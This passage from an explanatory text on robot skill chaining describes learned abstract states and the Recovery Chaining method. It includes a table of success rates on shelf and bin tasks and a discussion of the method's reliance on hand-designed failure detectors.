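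Rodriguez-Sanchez and Konidaris instead train abstract states to predict where each skill ends and whether it can start. For a simulated four-legged robot in a maze, the learned states kept the robot's position and the direction of its body but mostly ignored its leg joints, since the skills did not depend on them. These abstract states are continuous, and the same paper proves that a finite list of them can reproduce the skills' effects exactly only if the skills are strong subgoal options. Dividing a drawer's position into two ranges may therefore leave some error, because a drawer at 15 centimetres is harder to reach into than one at 19.

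Skills sometimes leave the robot in a poor state for starting the next skill, and a recovery skill repairs that state. In *Recovery Chaining*, Vats, Jha and colleagues (2024) ran a robot's ordinary skills in simulation and saved the states in which a detector stopped a skill. They then trained a recovery skill from those states. It could move the gripper in small steps or hand control to any of the ordinary skills. After a hand-over, the rest of the plan ran to the end, and the agent earned a reward only if the task succeeded.

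The table compares this with an earlier approach, in which the recovery skill aims for a region where the ordinary skills worked in previous data.

| Task | Ordinary skills only | Recovery to a region learned beforehand | Recovery Chaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move bread between bins | 70% | 76% | 90% |
| Put a box on a shelf | 51% | 56% | 83% |
| Put a box on a cluttered shelf | 38% | 43% | 57% |

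The new method recovered from about two thirds of the failures in the first two tasks and just under a third in the last. In one case, the box had tilted in the robot's grip. The recovery skill moved it deep into the shelf and then called the ordinary placing skill, which pushed the box upright against the back wall. The placing skill normally started outside the shelf, so a starting region learned from its usual runs would have excluded this solution. On a real robot, recovery worked in 14 of 15 trials.

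Vats and colleagues had to design the failure detectors by hand, using signs such as high contact forces. Their method also needs a simulator accurate enough to test whether the plan can still succeed. The method cannot help if the ordinary skills are unreliable everywhere.

A good recovery skill could reverse the choice between A and B. If it turned two thirds of A's poor arrivals into good ones, the chain through A would succeed 79% of the time, slightly more often than the chain through B. But the robot would first have to recognise a poor arrival. If its detector only tested whether the drawer was out by 15 centimetres, the recovery skill would never run after a poor arrival.
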